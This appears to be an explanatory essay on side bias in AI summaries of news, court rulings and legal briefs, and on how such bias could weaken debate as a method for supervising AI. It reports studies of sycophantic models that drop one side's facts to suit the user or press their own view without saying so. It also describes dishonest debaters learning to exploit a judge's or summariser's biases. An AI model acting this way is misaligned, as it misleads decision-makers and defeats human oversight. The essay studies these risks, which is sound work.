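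None of these studies had judges decide a case after reading AI summaries of two opposing briefs. Such an experiment would give every judge the same dispute and list of points, and vary only the verbs, hedges, labels and which side the summary ends on. Some judges would also get the full briefs, to show whether access to them removes any effect of the wording.

Recruiting enough judges would be difficult. To have an 80% chance of a statistically significant result, a study would need only about 30 judges in each group if the effect were as large as the one on shoppers. But if slanted wording raised a party's chance of winning from 45% to 55%, the study would need about 390 in each group, more than three times as many judges as answered the survey by Jaitley and colleagues. It would need considerably fewer if each judge decided several disputes, with the slant varying from one to the next.

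## Whose side does the summary take?

Position and length can favour either party, depending on the layout of the file. Two other explanations of side bias predict its direction. In the first, a summary leans towards the model's own views, meaning the positions it takes when forced to choose. If a model tends to side with suppliers, its summaries would be unfair to the warehouse owner in every court that used it. In the second, a summary leans towards the person who asked for it, so the owner's lawyer and the contractor's lawyer would get different summaries of the same file. An arbitrator would tend to get a summary that confirmed their existing beliefs.

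### Political lean in news summaries

Most of the evidence on the first account comes from political news. Vijay, Priyanshu and KhudaBukhsh (2024), in *When Neutral Summaries Are Not That Neutral*, collected 20,344 articles on abortion, guns, healthcare, immigration and LGBTQ+ rights. Four models wrote three summaries of each article: one favouring Democrats, one favouring Republicans, and a default summary with no political instruction. The researchers then trained classifiers, programs that sort texts into categories, to tell the default summaries from each partisan set. Their Polarization Index compares how often the classifiers succeeded:

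index = accuracy (Democratic or default?) − accuracy (Republican or default?)

A negative index means the default summaries were harder to tell from the Democratic ones, and so presumably more like them. The index averaged −2.83 percentage points overall, and its average was negative for each of the five topics. Model averages ranged from −4.86 for LLaMA-7B to −0.04 for Vicuna-7B, which leaned slightly towards Republicans on guns and healthcare. The single value furthest from zero was −9.49, for PaLM 2 on guns.

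These differences are small. On average, the classifiers were right about 55% of the time in the Democratic comparison and 58% in the Republican one, compared with 50% for guessing. Individual summaries could still be strikingly partisan. In a shorter version of the paper, Vijay and colleagues describe summaries of an article about hoax shooting calls to schools in New Mexico. The default summary called for stricter gun laws in nearly the same words as the Democratic version, while the Republican version focused on the police investigation.

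The index has two weaknesses as a measure of the model's lean. It doesn't account for the slant of the articles, which came from Google News. If most of them leaned towards Democrats, faithful summaries would too. The index also depends on how much each partisan instruction changes the text. If a model changes the text more when asked to favour Republicans, its default summary will look closer to the Democratic version even if the default is neutral.

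*When Bigger Isn't Better* avoids the first weakness by giving 13 open models equal numbers of left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning articles about the same event. A classifier then estimated how much of each summary leaned each way. The table shows the right-leaning share minus the left-leaning share, in percentage points, with each model's size in billions of parameters.

| Family | Smallest model to largest |
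|---|---|
| Gemma-3 | −3.9 (1B), +32.2 (4B), +28.5 (12B), +40.5 (27B) |
| Llama-3 | +18.8 (1B), +19.0 (3B), +14.8 (8B), +18.2 (70B) |
| Qwen2.5 | −14.7 (1.5B), −0.8 (3B), +3.8 (7B), +3.3 (32B), +24.5 (72B) |

Within Qwen2.5, which the paper describes as the left-leaning family, only the two smallest models produced more left-leaning than right-leaning text, one of them by less than a point. The smallest produced the most left-leaning text of any model. The Llama models all leaned right, as did every Gemma model except the smallest. Centre views made up well under a third of the text from every model.

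### Why the two studies disagree

The studies tested different models, and the four that Vijay and colleagues tested date from 2023 or earlier. The studies also measured different things. For example, a summary that reports a Republican senator's criticisms at length might count as right-leaning in the second study without resembling the pro-Republican rewrites in the first.

The classifier in the second study may account for much of the apparent lean to the right. The researchers compared its output with an ideal of one third each for left, centre and right, which assumes that it would also divide the balanced source articles into thirds. They didn't report whether it does. If it often labels plain reporting as right-leaning and seldom labels text as centre, every model's summaries will seem to lean right and include too little from the centre. The scorer that Kennedy and colleagues used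 tended instead to label texts "centre", and their summaries seemed to cluster there.

A faulty classifier can't so easily explain the differences between models, because they all summarised the same articles. *A Multifaceted Analysis of Social Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) also found differences between models, using another measure. Models wrote neutral summaries of 1,018 reports from centrist outlets, and the researchers compared the summaries with left-leaning and right-leaning coverage of the same events. Gemini's summaries were closer to both than the other models' were. That could be a sign of balance, or Gemini may have kept more of the facts that all the reports shared.

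Larger models didn't lean less. The Llama gap was about the same at 70 billion parameters as at one billion, and the largest Gemma and Qwen models leaned further right than the smallest. This isn't very surprising, since the researchers asked for a "comprehensive summary" without mentioning balance, so a model that was better at following instructions wouldn't necessarily write a more balanced summary. If the lean comes from the training text, a larger model may also learn it more thoroughly. The researchers didn't test either explanation, and with only three model families, it is hard to separate the effect of size from other differences in training.

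### Comparing each summary with its source

Xia, Batorski and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias*, had the AI features in Chrome, Edge and Perplexity's Comet browser summarise 13,777 articles from five left-leaning, five centrist and five right-leaning American outlets. A language model rated the stance of every article and summary towards each party, and the researchers compared each summary's ratings with those of its original article.

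The summaries mostly toned down partisanship, but they did so unevenly. They softened 41.2% of the articles favourable to Republicans and only 22.6% of those critical of Republicans. They softened articles favourable to Democrats and articles critical of Democrats at almost the same rate, 34.9% and 33.3%. The gap for Republicans appeared in all three browsers and on every topic. Edge also softened 53% of right-leaning articles and 34% of left-leaning ones, a difference that didn't appear in the other two browsers. Factual accuracy hardly varied with the outlet's politics, so an accuracy check would not have detected these differences.

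Whether the result hurts Republicans depends on whether one looks at the ratio of critical to favourable summaries or the total amount of criticism. The sample had 4,203 articles critical of Republicans and 835 favourable ones, a ratio of about 5 to 1. Softening at those rates would leave about 3,250 critical and 490 favourable summaries, a ratio closer to 7 to 1. But it would also remove about 950 critical stances and only 340 favourable ones, so someone who read all the summaries would see less criticism of Republicans than someone who read all the articles.

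Xia and colleagues suggest that the asymmetry may come from how articles express their stance. For example, praise might consist mainly of admiring adjectives, which a summary can leave out, while criticism might rest on a court case, which it has to include. The Claude models' fuller coverage of left-of-centre parties in the European Parliament is open to a similar objection, because those parties' speeches may have differed from the others in more than their politics.

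The news studies give good evidence that some models lean, but not that all of them lean the same way. None of the studies established each model's own position on the issue, so they can't show that the lean came from the model's views, as the first account requires.

### Measuring a model's own position

*Advising or Convincing?* (Pradhan, Fore and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 220 contested questions about public policy, moral dilemmas, social conventions, software choices and how far to trust AI. Each question had two opposing answers. The researchers first had each model choose between them six times, and treated its usual choice as its own position. "Position" here describes the model's answers, and doesn't require it to have beliefs in any deeper sense.

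In new conversations, a user then asked for help thinking the question through, sometimes leaning towards the model's choice and sometimes against it. Two other models scored each reply from −4 to +4, where a positive score here means that the reply supported the choice the first model had made. If *w* is the score when the user leans with the model and *a* is the score when the user leans against it, then:

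own influence = (*w* + *a*) / 2

user influence = (*w* − *a*) / 2

A model that always supported its own side would score 4 and 0, while one that always agreed with the user would score 0 and 4. The table gives the averages for the 50 policy questions.

| Model | Own influence | User influence | Replies with no verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 1.52 | 1.41 | 3% |
| Ministral 14B | 0.30 | 3.04 | 25% |
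| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.25 | 2.84 | 13% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.19 | 2.75 | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.31 | 0.67 | 89% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 0.04 | 0.64 | 88% |

Ministral, Qwen and GPT mostly followed the user, while Claude and Muse usually declined to pick a side. Pradhan and colleagues say that Grok overrides the user, which it did on some questions. For example, all six of its replies about cancelling student debt began with "No", whichever way the user leaned. On average, however, Grok's reply to a user who disagreed with it scored 1.52 − 1.41, or about 0.1, which is close to balanced. Own influence was more than four times as strong on the moral questions as on the policy questions.

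When the researchers instead asked for the best argument for an assigned side, the differences almost disappeared. Every model argued for the side it was assigned, with an average user influence of 3.87 out of 4 and almost no trace of its own choice. However, the graders were told to score only which side a text supported and how fully, not its quality or persuasiveness, so a model could have argued its own side more skilfully without affecting the score.

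The three open models' internal activity still reflected their own positions. Pradhan and colleagues trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads this activity, to detect whether a request agreed with the model's choice. On policy questions, it identified Ministral's side 88% of the time, against a baseline of 53%, even though Ministral's replies followed the user closely. When a user wanted help thinking, altering the activity to oppose the model's side reversed the side favored by the average reply in two of the three models. The same change had little effect on the arguments they wrote for an assigned side. The model's position seems to be available in both tasks but to affect the text only in some cases.

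Readers may not notice when a summary takes a side. Replies criticised the user's position one-sidedly in 46% of cases where the user disagreed with the model, compared with 16% where the user agreed. About 85% of the critical replies never mentioned that the model had a view.

The models in the experiment could write for a side they would not choose. This is encouraging for summaries, because presenting the contractor's case and then the owner's is a similar task. But the experiment didn't involve summarising, which falls somewhere between arguing an assigned side and giving advice. A summary presents other people's views, as an assigned argument does, but the person requesting it often has to make a decision. A model might therefore select different points from the same file when told "Summarise these submissions" than when told "help me decide this case". The models also had no source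 text to omit points from, and every user in the experiment stated a preference, which a careful arbitrator would not do.

### Swiss judgments for different readers

Cho and colleagues' study of Swiss rulings is the closest test in law of the second account. Half of the 200 rulings were criminal cases and half were private disputes. OpenAI's o1 and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B each summarised every ruling four times, with only the request varying.

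The request with no role was "Please summarize the judgment." A second addressed the model as a judge who had to be impartial. In criminal cases, the third addressed it as a prosecutor who had to consider evidence on both sides, and the fourth as a defence lawyer. In private disputes, the third and fourth addressed it as a lawyer for each side. The lawyers' prompts asked for arguments that would help the client, the facts supporting them, and replies to the other side. They therefore tested whether models would take sides when told to, not whether they would do so unasked.

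The table shows the inclusion gap between favourable and unfavourable items, in percentage points. A positive number means the summaries favour the defendant in criminal cases and the party that brought the appeal in private ones. Each cell gives the results from two grading models. The last row is for summaries that experts wrote for a Swiss law blog.

| Reader | Criminal, facts | Criminal, reasoning | Private, facts | Private, reasoning |
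|---|---|---|---|---|
| No role | +4.7 / +4.8 | −4.4 / −6.1 | +3.2 / −4.0 | −11.0 / −9.4 |
| Judge | +2.6 / +3.0 | −7.1 / −9.7 | +2.1 / +1.3 | −6.7 / −6.7 |
| Prosecutor | +0.1 / +1.9 | −9.3 / −10.5 | | |
| Defence lawyer | +1.2 / +4.1 | −2.5 / −3.6 | | |
| Appellant's lawyer | | | +2.2 / −1.9 | −3.5 / −4.9 |
| Respondent's lawyer | | | +0.6 / −4.4 | −4.1 / −2.5 |
| Expert summary | +1.2 / +4.1 | −3.7 / −6.2 | +0.1 / −4.6 | −1.4 / −3.1 |

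The gaps on facts were small, and for 14 of the 20 figures they were smaller than the spread between different combinations of models. Role had its clearest effect on the reasoning in criminal cases, where the prosecutor's summaries were about 7 points less favourable to the defence than the defence lawyer's.

That comparison is uneven because the prosecutor's prompt included a request for both sides and the defence lawyer's did not. Comparing the two lawyers in private disputes is a cleaner test, since their prompts matched. The appellant's lawyer got summaries that were more favourable to the appellant on facts, by 1.6 or 2.5 points depending on the grader. On reasoning, the difference was 0.6 points with one grader and −2.4 with the other, meaning that the second grader found the summaries for the appellant's lawyer less favourable to the appellant. These effects are very small for prompts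 that openly requested help with one side.

The three annotators with Swiss legal training saw a much larger effect. They judged all of o1's summaries for the defence lawyer favourable to the defence, compared with fewer than 20% of its summaries for the prosecutor. They read only five criminal cases, but a difference that large is unlikely to be due to chance alone. The inclusion gap probably misses most of what the lawyers' prompts changed. o1's summaries for a defence lawyer averaged 670 words, compared with 337 when the prompt gave no role. But the lawyers' summaries generally contained fewer of the facts, so much of the extra length was probably argument.

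Cho and colleagues also conclude that selective inclusion persists when a prompt calls for balance, and there is some support for this. The prompts that assigned the role of an impartial judge or of a prosecutor who considers both sides each produced reasoning about 3 to 5 points less favourable to the defence than the prompt that assigned no role. But a gap under a balancing instruction doesn't necessarily mean the instruction failed, since the expert summaries had gaps too.

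A preliminary test in the paper is weaker evidence. OpenAI's o3-mini compared o1's summaries with the expert ones and rated o1's for bias out of ten. The summaries for the lawyers scored about half a point higher than those for the judge, but even the judge's averaged 6.5. The prompt had told the grader that the expert summary was neutral and the other was "tailored to support" a particular reader. The experiments on labels showed that such a description can influence a grader before it has compared the texts.

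### When nobody specifies a reader

The summaries with no assigned role were often not neutral either. In criminal cases, they favoured the defendant on facts more than any other kind of summary did. In private disputes, they kept 9 to 11 points less of the reasoning that helped the appellant than of the reasoning that hurt them. The gap in expert summaries was only 1 to 3 points, so this is the study's best evidence of unprompted bias.

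A summary can leave out a point that helps the losing side, as one criminal case shows. A Serbian man had stayed in Switzerland after his residence permit expired because, he said, his passport renewal was late. The authorities deported him, convicted him in his absence and announced the conviction in an official gazette. When he returned more than four years later, they jailed him, and he asked for another chance to object. The Federal Supreme Court refused, saying he should have expected a decision and arranged to receive it. But it acknowledged that the authorities could have told him to leave an address, and that this would have been desirable. The expert summary quotes that concession. The summaries that o1 and Llama wrote with no assigned role leave it out, as does the one o1 wrote for a judge. The concession didn't change the result, but the man's lawyer would want the next judge to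 see it.

Cho and colleagues suggest that a summary with no assigned reader may align with the party seeking relief or defending against charges. In criminal cases, this fits the results for facts but not for reasoning. In private disputes, the two graders disagreed about the direction of the gap in facts. The researchers also labelled each item from only one party's point of view and say future work should measure both.

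Another explanation is that the sources already had a winner. A good summary of a judgment has to explain why the court decided as it did, so it should favour the winner's reasoning. Prosecutors won 57% of the criminal cases and respondents won 64% of the private ones, so this would push the gaps in reasoning below zero. But it probably explains only part of the gaps. If summaries kept the winner's reasoning 20 points more often than the loser's in every case, the average gap for the defence would be 0.43 × 20 − 0.57 × 20, or −2.8 points. The observed gaps for the judge and the prosecutor were between −7 and −11. The paper doesn't calculate the gap separately for cases each side won, which would show how much the outcome matters.

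A Swiss ruling records only facts that the parties accepted or that one of them proved, so the court has already done much of the selecting. The warehouse parties' briefs, by contrast, would contain rival versions of the breakdown and no finding about which was true. A model summarising them would have more freedom to adapt its selection to the reader, and no outcome to organise the summary around. The effect of role could therefore be larger with briefs than with judgments, but this study can't show whether it is.

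### The same event, a different user

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with its user. It can occur even when the user doesn't ask for agreement or express an opinion. In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models short accounts of 450 invented news events, each containing evidence for both the left and the right. They kept each account the same but varied whether it came with a description of the user's political group, an opinion in the user's voice, both, or neither.

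A panel of three models, including two of the 13, checked each response for several kinds of bias, including leaving out one side's facts or arguments while presenting the other's. The panel found such omissions in 9% of responses when the prompt gave no information about the user. The rate rose to 20% when the prompt included the user's political group, 28% when it included the user's opinion and 39% when it included both. All 13 models shifted their stance towards the one they associated with the user's group.

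A model that reacted little to the user's group could still react strongly to the user's stated opinion, and vice versa. Kimi K2.5 reacted most strongly to the group but moved against the stated opinion, while Llama 3.3 70B reacted weakly to the group and strongly to the opinion. Across the 13 models, the rankings for group and opinion had a correlation of −0.76. A court that tested a tool only for agreement with a judge's stated opinion could miss its response to the judge's background.

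The responses were commentaries of up to 200 words, not summaries. The instructions were to give an opinion on the news for this user, which invites more adaptation than "summarise this". The opinions also added text arguing for one side, so some of the omissions may have been a response to the extra argument instead of the user's preference. The group descriptions avoid that problem because they didn't discuss the event. The check of the graders was also limited. On 100 responses to prompts with both kinds of information, their average stance scores correlated at 0.63 with human ratings, which is only moderate agreement.

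### Telling the two accounts apart

The same design works for disputes. A tester would give a model the same two submissions in the same order and change only one sentence about the reader. In the warehouse case, the arbitrator might state no view, say "I am inclined to agree with the contractor", or say "I am inclined to agree with the owner". Every version would ask for a neutral summary, whereas the Swiss lawyers' prompts asked the model to help a side. The two accounts predict different inclusion gaps, shown here with invented numbers for a model that favours the contractor. Positive gaps favour the contractor.

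| Reader's stated view | Model's own view only | Reader's view only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +0.10 | 0 | +0.10 |
| Agrees with the contractor | +0.10 | +0.15 | +0.25 |
| Agrees with the owner | +0.10 | −0.15 | −0.05 |

The arithmetic is the same as for a swap test. In the last column, half the sum of the two opinionated readers' gaps is +0.10, which is the lean that remains whoever is reading. Half the difference is 0.15, which is the effect of the reader. Fu and colleagues found that models can react differently to identities and opinions, so the tester should repeat the comparison with roles, such as "I represent the owner". The tester should also average the results over many disputes and both orders of the submissions.

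As in a swap test, the constant lean could still reflect the strength or wording of the points instead of the model's views. To check, the tester could borrow the first step from Pradhan and colleagues and have each model choose a winner in a separate conversation, then compare summaries of the disputes where two models chose different winners. Both models have read the same file, so if each gives the better summary to the party it chose across many disputes, neither the merits nor the wording can easily explain it.

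Each run should start in a new conversation with any memory of earlier ones turned off. Cho and colleagues warn that a model may infer a reader's role from previous exchanges. A lawyer who has spent a week drafting for the owner could get a summary that favours the owner after typing only "please summarise". A separate test could keep that request the same and vary only the earlier conversation.

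## What does side bias mean for debate as a way to supervise AI?

In the warehouse case, a lopsided summary would harm one party once. In debate, the judge's verdicts can also be used to train the two AI debaters, so a summary that favours one kind of argument could affect how they argue from then on.

### Why the judge need not check everything

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed the scheme in *AI safety via debate* for questions that are too hard for a person to answer, or even to check an answer to. It works like a game:

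1. Two AI systems see a question, and each states an answer.
2. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed number.
3. The judge reads the exchange and decides which system said the most useful true things.
4. One system's win is the other's loss, and training makes each better at winning.

The systems may give the same answer, so neither has to defend a false one. But experimenters often assign one of them the wrong answer to see whether the correct answer wins.

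Debate depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If that is true, a system that lies will usually lose to one that points out the lie, and both do best by being honest. Irving and colleagues treat the claim as something to test in each setting.

"AI safety via debate" illustrates the game with a question about where to go on holiday. One system says Alaska, and the other says Bali, which sounds warmer. The first replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second answers that an express service takes only two weeks. Each system has a reason to raise the best objection it can find, so if the loser had a better one, it should have used it. The judge can therefore decide from a single line of argument, without seeing a full comparison of the two places.

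It is easier to see how debate reduces the judge's work when the question is about numbers. Suppose one system gives a false count of the prime numbers below a million. Its opponent asks for separate counts for the lower and upper halves of the range. If these add up to the false total, at least one is wrong, and the opponent picks that half to divide again. After about twenty rounds, the two systems disagree about a single number, which the judge can test. The judge has checked some additions and one number instead of a million. But the verdict depends on every round, so a summary could safely leave out very little.

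Irving and colleagues also state the argument in terms of complexity theory, which studies how much computation a problem needs. Let *H* be the judge, a fast procedure that reads a question *q* and some statements and answers yes or no. When one system argues alone, its answer passes if

there is an *x* such that *H*(*q*, *x*) = yes

An opponent makes the test stricter:

there is an *x* such that, for every reply *y*, *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) = yes

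If both sides debate perfectly for enough rounds, a judge capable only of fast checks can settle any problem in PSPACE, a large class that includes perfect play in Go with a limited number of moves. The original theory allowed the honest side an unrealistic amount of computation. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents versions in which the honest side can always succeed with a feasible amount, even if the dishonest side uses far more.

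In these formulas, the judge reads the statements themselves. If a summariser *S* condenses them first, the judge sees only *S*(*x*, *y*). If *S* always dropped the reply, the second formula would reduce to the first, and the judge would in effect hear only one system's argument.

### Where the argument gets shorter

Debate already relies on condensing, because the debaters choose what to say. This can work well even when they leave out almost everything. In a small experiment by Irving and colleagues, the judge was an image classifier that had to recognise a handwritten digit from six pixels. It was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random, but when an honest and a lying debater took turns choosing them, the honest one won 88.9% of the time. The debaters couldn't misreport a pixel, and the liar had to name its false digit in advance. When the liar didn't have to do this, the honest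 debater won 74.4% of the time.

Choosing good evidence is harder with text. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, a 2024 paper on reading-comprehension questions, reports that human judges gave the wrong answer in 161 of 953 cases. It attributes most of the wrong verdicts in debates to the debater arguing for the right answer, mainly because that debater chose poor quotations.

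A separate model may also shorten the transcript for a person with little time or a model that can't take in the whole text. The summary can misrepresent how contested a point was. *Evaluating LLM-Driven Summarisation of Parliamentary Debates with Computational Argumentation* (2026) scores support for a proposal from 0 to 1, based on the arguments for and against it. One provision in a European Parliament resolution scored 0.47 in the original debate, meaning slight net opposition. It scored 0.54 in a summary by a Claude Sonnet model and 0.89 in one by a Claude Haiku model, so the Haiku summary made a disputed provision look almost uncontroversial. The researchers chose this provision because its scores varied the most, and they did not test what readers would conclude.

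A judge model may summarise the debate in its working notes before deciding. Neither debater sees these notes, and the judge may rely on them more than on the transcript.

An omission from a summary can do more damage in debate than in arbitration because a debater's silence counts as evidence. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) describes an approach in which a debater's failure to refute an argument could serve as reliable proof of the other side's position. If a summary leaves out a rebuttal, the opposing argument looks unanswered, and a judge following this approach would treat the point as settled.

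### One lost rebuttal

Suppose two systems debate whether a hospital should install an update to the software that calculates drug doses. The dishonest side argues that the update is safe because it passed all 400 tests, another hospital has used it for a month, and a senior engineer approved it. All three claims are true. The honest side has one decisive rebuttal. The update doubles the dose for children under 10 kilograms, and none of the tests included such a child.

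Assume that the judge is right 90% of the time with this rebuttal and 40% of the time without it. If the summary keeps the rebuttal with probability *k*, then:

accuracy = 0.9*k* + 0.4(1 − *k*) = 0.4 + 0.5*k*

Accuracy is 80% at *k* = 0.8 and 70% at *k* = 0.6. Below *k* = 0.2, the judge is less accurate than random guessing.

This can happen even if the summariser favours neither side. Suppose it keeps each point from either side independently with probability 0.8. The expected inclusion gap is then zero, so a test for side bias would find nothing wrong. But if any one of the dishonest side's three points is enough to make the update look safe, at least one of them appears in 99.2% of summaries, while the rebuttal appears in only 80%. Accuracy would still fall by ten percentage points.

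Losing equal amounts from both sides could help the honest side in other debates, such as one where a lie depends on a single invented fact and the honest side has several independent answers. But debate tends to produce the first pattern. Irving and colleagues want the judge to accept that one flaw is enough to defeat an argument, so the honest side has good reason to concentrate on its best objection.

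A summary might also make the judge more accurate by removing distractions. At *k* = 0.8, this gain couldn't make up for the loss, because even a judge who was always right with the rebuttal would reach only 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.4, or 88%. At *k* = 0.95, the judge would need to be right about 93% of the time with the rebuttal instead of 90%, which is more plausible.

### Why a lean is worse than random loss

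Training makes a debater more likely to do whatever has won before. In the example, if a summariser drops a fifth of decisive rebuttals at random, the honest side still wins 80% of the time. The mistakes slow learning, but over thousands of debates honesty earns more reward than lying.

The outcome is different if the losses follow a pattern. Suppose another summariser keeps 90% of ordinary rebuttals but only 10% of those that depend on an exception, like the one about small children. Suppose also that an exception decides one question in ten. The table shows the judge's accuracy with each summariser, calculated with the same formula.

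| Questions | Random loss | Lean against exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (90% of questions) | 80% | 85% |
| Decided by an exception (10%) | 80% | 45% |
| All questions | 80% | 81% |
| All questions, if half are decided by an exception | 80% | 65% |

A developer who tested both summarisers before training would slightly prefer the one with the lean. But with that summariser, the dishonest side wins 55% of the time when an exception decides the question, so training rewards lying in those debates. If the debaters also learned to pick false answers that only an exception can refute, such debates would become more common. In the last row, they make up half of the total and accuracy falls to 65%.

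The digit experiment gives a small example of this. When the judge saw random pixels, its mistakes were spread fairly evenly over the digits, but the debaters' successful lies mostly involved 8 and 9. Irving and colleagues think this happened because the rules let debaters reveal only pixels that were part of the digit. The honest debater therefore couldn't show an empty space where an 8 would have had a line. This restriction applied equally to both debaters, but it helped the one lying about these digits.

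A debater can learn to exploit only some of a summariser's biases. If software assigns the speaking order at random, a debater can't learn to go first. It can learn to repeat a point, give it more text or state it without qualifications, and the experiments on omission and framing suggest that a summariser may respond to some of these habits. The honest side can learn them too, which would cancel part of the effect. For example, it can repeat the point about small children until a summary is almost sure to include it. But the honest side can't drop a qualification that makes its answer true, a constraint that a dishonest debater often doesn't have.

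### Judges that check and judges that summarise

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports a related difference in how judge models read a debate. One model, the proposer, wrote a program or solved a visual logic puzzle and argued that its solution was correct. A second copy of the model, the critic, agreed or disagreed and gave reasons. A weaker model judged whether the solution was correct, both after reading this debate and, for comparison, after reading only the proposer's side.

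The researchers measured the judge's performance with an F1 score that gives both possible answers equal weight, as in the Korean court benchmark, so a judge can't do well by approving everything. They also reviewed transcripts in which the judge reached the right verdict, to see how often it had checked the solution for itself.

| Debaters and judge | Task | Gain from debate (points) | Judge checked, proposer only | Judge checked, debate |
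|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, judged by Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged by Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, judged by Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, judged by gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, judged by Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

Debate helped in the first three pairings and made no significant difference in the other two. With a simpler prompt for the judge, the gain in the first pairing shrank to 7.3 points but remained significant. In the three pairings where debate helped, it mainly reduced how often the judge approved wrong solutions, by 7 to 10 percentage points. This error matters more in training than rejecting a right answer, because rewarding a wrong answer reinforces flawed reasoning, while rejecting a right one only withholds a reward.

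Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps only if the critic is better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge verifies the critic's claims rather than summarising them as testimony. The judges in the last two pairings often reported what the critic had said without working through it.

Five pairings are too few to show how much the second condition matters by itself. In both unsuccessful pairings, the critic was also no better than the judge at spotting wrong solutions, so the judge had little to gain from checking what it said. An experiment could isolate the second condition's effect by giving the same judge the same debates and telling it either to check each claim or to summarise the speeches first.

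These judges all had the full transcript, so the study didn't test summaries, but it suggests how a summary could do harm without omitting any point. Suppose the critic says that a program returns 7 for an empty list when it should return 0. A judge can check this by following the program. If the judge reads only a summary saying that the critic "found an error with unusual inputs", there is nothing specific to check, and the judge has to decide whether to believe the critic. This might make a careful judge behave more like the judges in the last two rows.

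Cutting whole rounds from a debate transcript might be safer than compressing all of it. When Elasky and colleagues removed every speech after the opening speeches, the judges in the successful pairings reached the same verdict 94% to 99% of the time. But these judges could see the complete task and solution, and the critic had usually made its useful point in its opening speech. In the hospital example, the decisive point might come only in reply to the claim about the 400 tests.

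### Resolving the disagreement instead

Debate is also not always the best way to use two advisers. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared debate with a format in which two models tried to resolve their disagreement. Each model looked for the premise or step they disagreed on and could adopt the other's answer. In the debate format, each had to defend its first answer for five turns.

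The researchers drew questions from three sets of expert-level problems and used only those on which the two models disagreed and one was right. They averaged the results over two pairs of models and two weak judges, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B.

| Method | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Judge without help | 19.6% |
| Debate | 49.2% |
| Two separate cases, with no replies | 57.0% |
| Resolving the disagreement | 62.1% |
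| Always accepting the stronger model's answer | 64.6% |

The collaborative format beat debate in 10 of 12 comparisons. Debate was far better than no help, but a coin toss between the two models' answers would have been right 50% of the time. So on average, these judges learned almost nothing from the debates about which side to believe.

The collaborative format did better partly because it left the judge little to do. The models reached agreement in at least 96% of cases, and GPT-4o-mini accepted the agreed answer 605 times out of 607. A bad summary could hardly affect these verdicts, but the judge also provided little supervision, since it would almost always approve a wrong answer if both models settled on one. Jiang and colleagues assume that the models are basically honest, whereas debate is mainly meant to help when one of them may not be. With stronger judges, debate had a small advantage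 of about three or four points.

Two separate cases also beat debate. Jiang and colleagues suggest that on very hard questions, following a long exchange may hinder a judge more than the replies help. If so, a good summary might have helped these judges, although a summary that left out the replies would have given them something like the two separate cases. The study didn't test this.

### Who speaks first

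The order of speeches may affect a verdict even when the judge reads every word. In a study at Brown University, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people each read one AI-written debate about a detective story and decide who was guilty. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* reports that 63% chose the real culprit when the correct side spoke first, and 41% when it spoke second. Among the 72 people who read unaltered debates, the figures were 75% and 32%. In the other debates, the researchers had changed how one side presented its case, which shifted verdicts towards that side by an average of 8.6 percentage points, whether or not it was right.

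The difference between 63% and 41% is weaker evidence that speaking first helps than it looks, because the study had only four stories and the speaking order never changed within a story. The next table shows accuracy by story for the 242 people whose written explanations the researchers analysed.

| Story | Side accusing the real culprit | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| *Our Quarterback Is Missing* | Spoke first | 72% |
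| *The Diamond Necklace* | Spoke first | 66% |
| *The Mystery of the Leprechaun's Trophy* | Spoke second | 51% |
| *The Missing Briefcase* | Spoke second | 29% |

The true side spoke first in both of the stories that people found easiest. Speaking first may have made those stories easier, or they may have been easier anyway. Even if order had no effect, assigning it at random would give the true side the first speech in the two easiest stories one time in six. Liu and colleagues say that their design avoids this problem because each order appears in two stories, but two stories per order are too few to balance out differences in difficulty. Adding participants wouldn't fix this, but running a swap test on each story would.

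In *When Order Matters*, Xu, Hooi and Qiao (2026) did reverse the speaking order while keeping the questions and models the same. One stronger and two weaker models discussed multiple-choice questions for four rounds and then voted. When the stronger model spoke last, it had less influence and the group's answers were less accurate. This is better evidence that order matters, but the study had no judge. The first speaker can change what the others say next, which is different from a judge favouring the first speech in a finished transcript.

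Going first isn't always an advantage. In the experiment with digits, the honest side won 87.4% of debates when it moved first and 90.4% when the liar did. Xu and colleagues also cite a study in which views placed later in a text had more influence on the models reading it.

Irving and colleagues expected that speaking order might matter and suggested several remedies. The debaters could make their statements simultaneously, or the judge could compare two debates with the roles reversed. The judge could also give the disadvantaged side a head start, as in Go, where the second player gets extra points. These remedies change the debate, but a model that summarises the transcript would still have to read one side's statement before the other's, so the order effects found in summaries could still appear.

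### Can the opponent object to a bad summary?

Debate may correct side bias on its own, because each side wants to win and the side that a summary harms has a strong reason to object. Irving and colleagues propose something similar for questions that involve many pieces of evidence. One debater summarises the evidence, and the other can challenge any part of the summary until they reach a single point that the judge can check.

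Some evidence suggests that an opponent helps important material reach the judge. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, some people judged after talking to a single adviser, who might be arguing for the wrong answer. These judges most often erred because they failed to get the key evidence out of the adviser. They asked for it, often without success, whereas an opponent could have quoted it.

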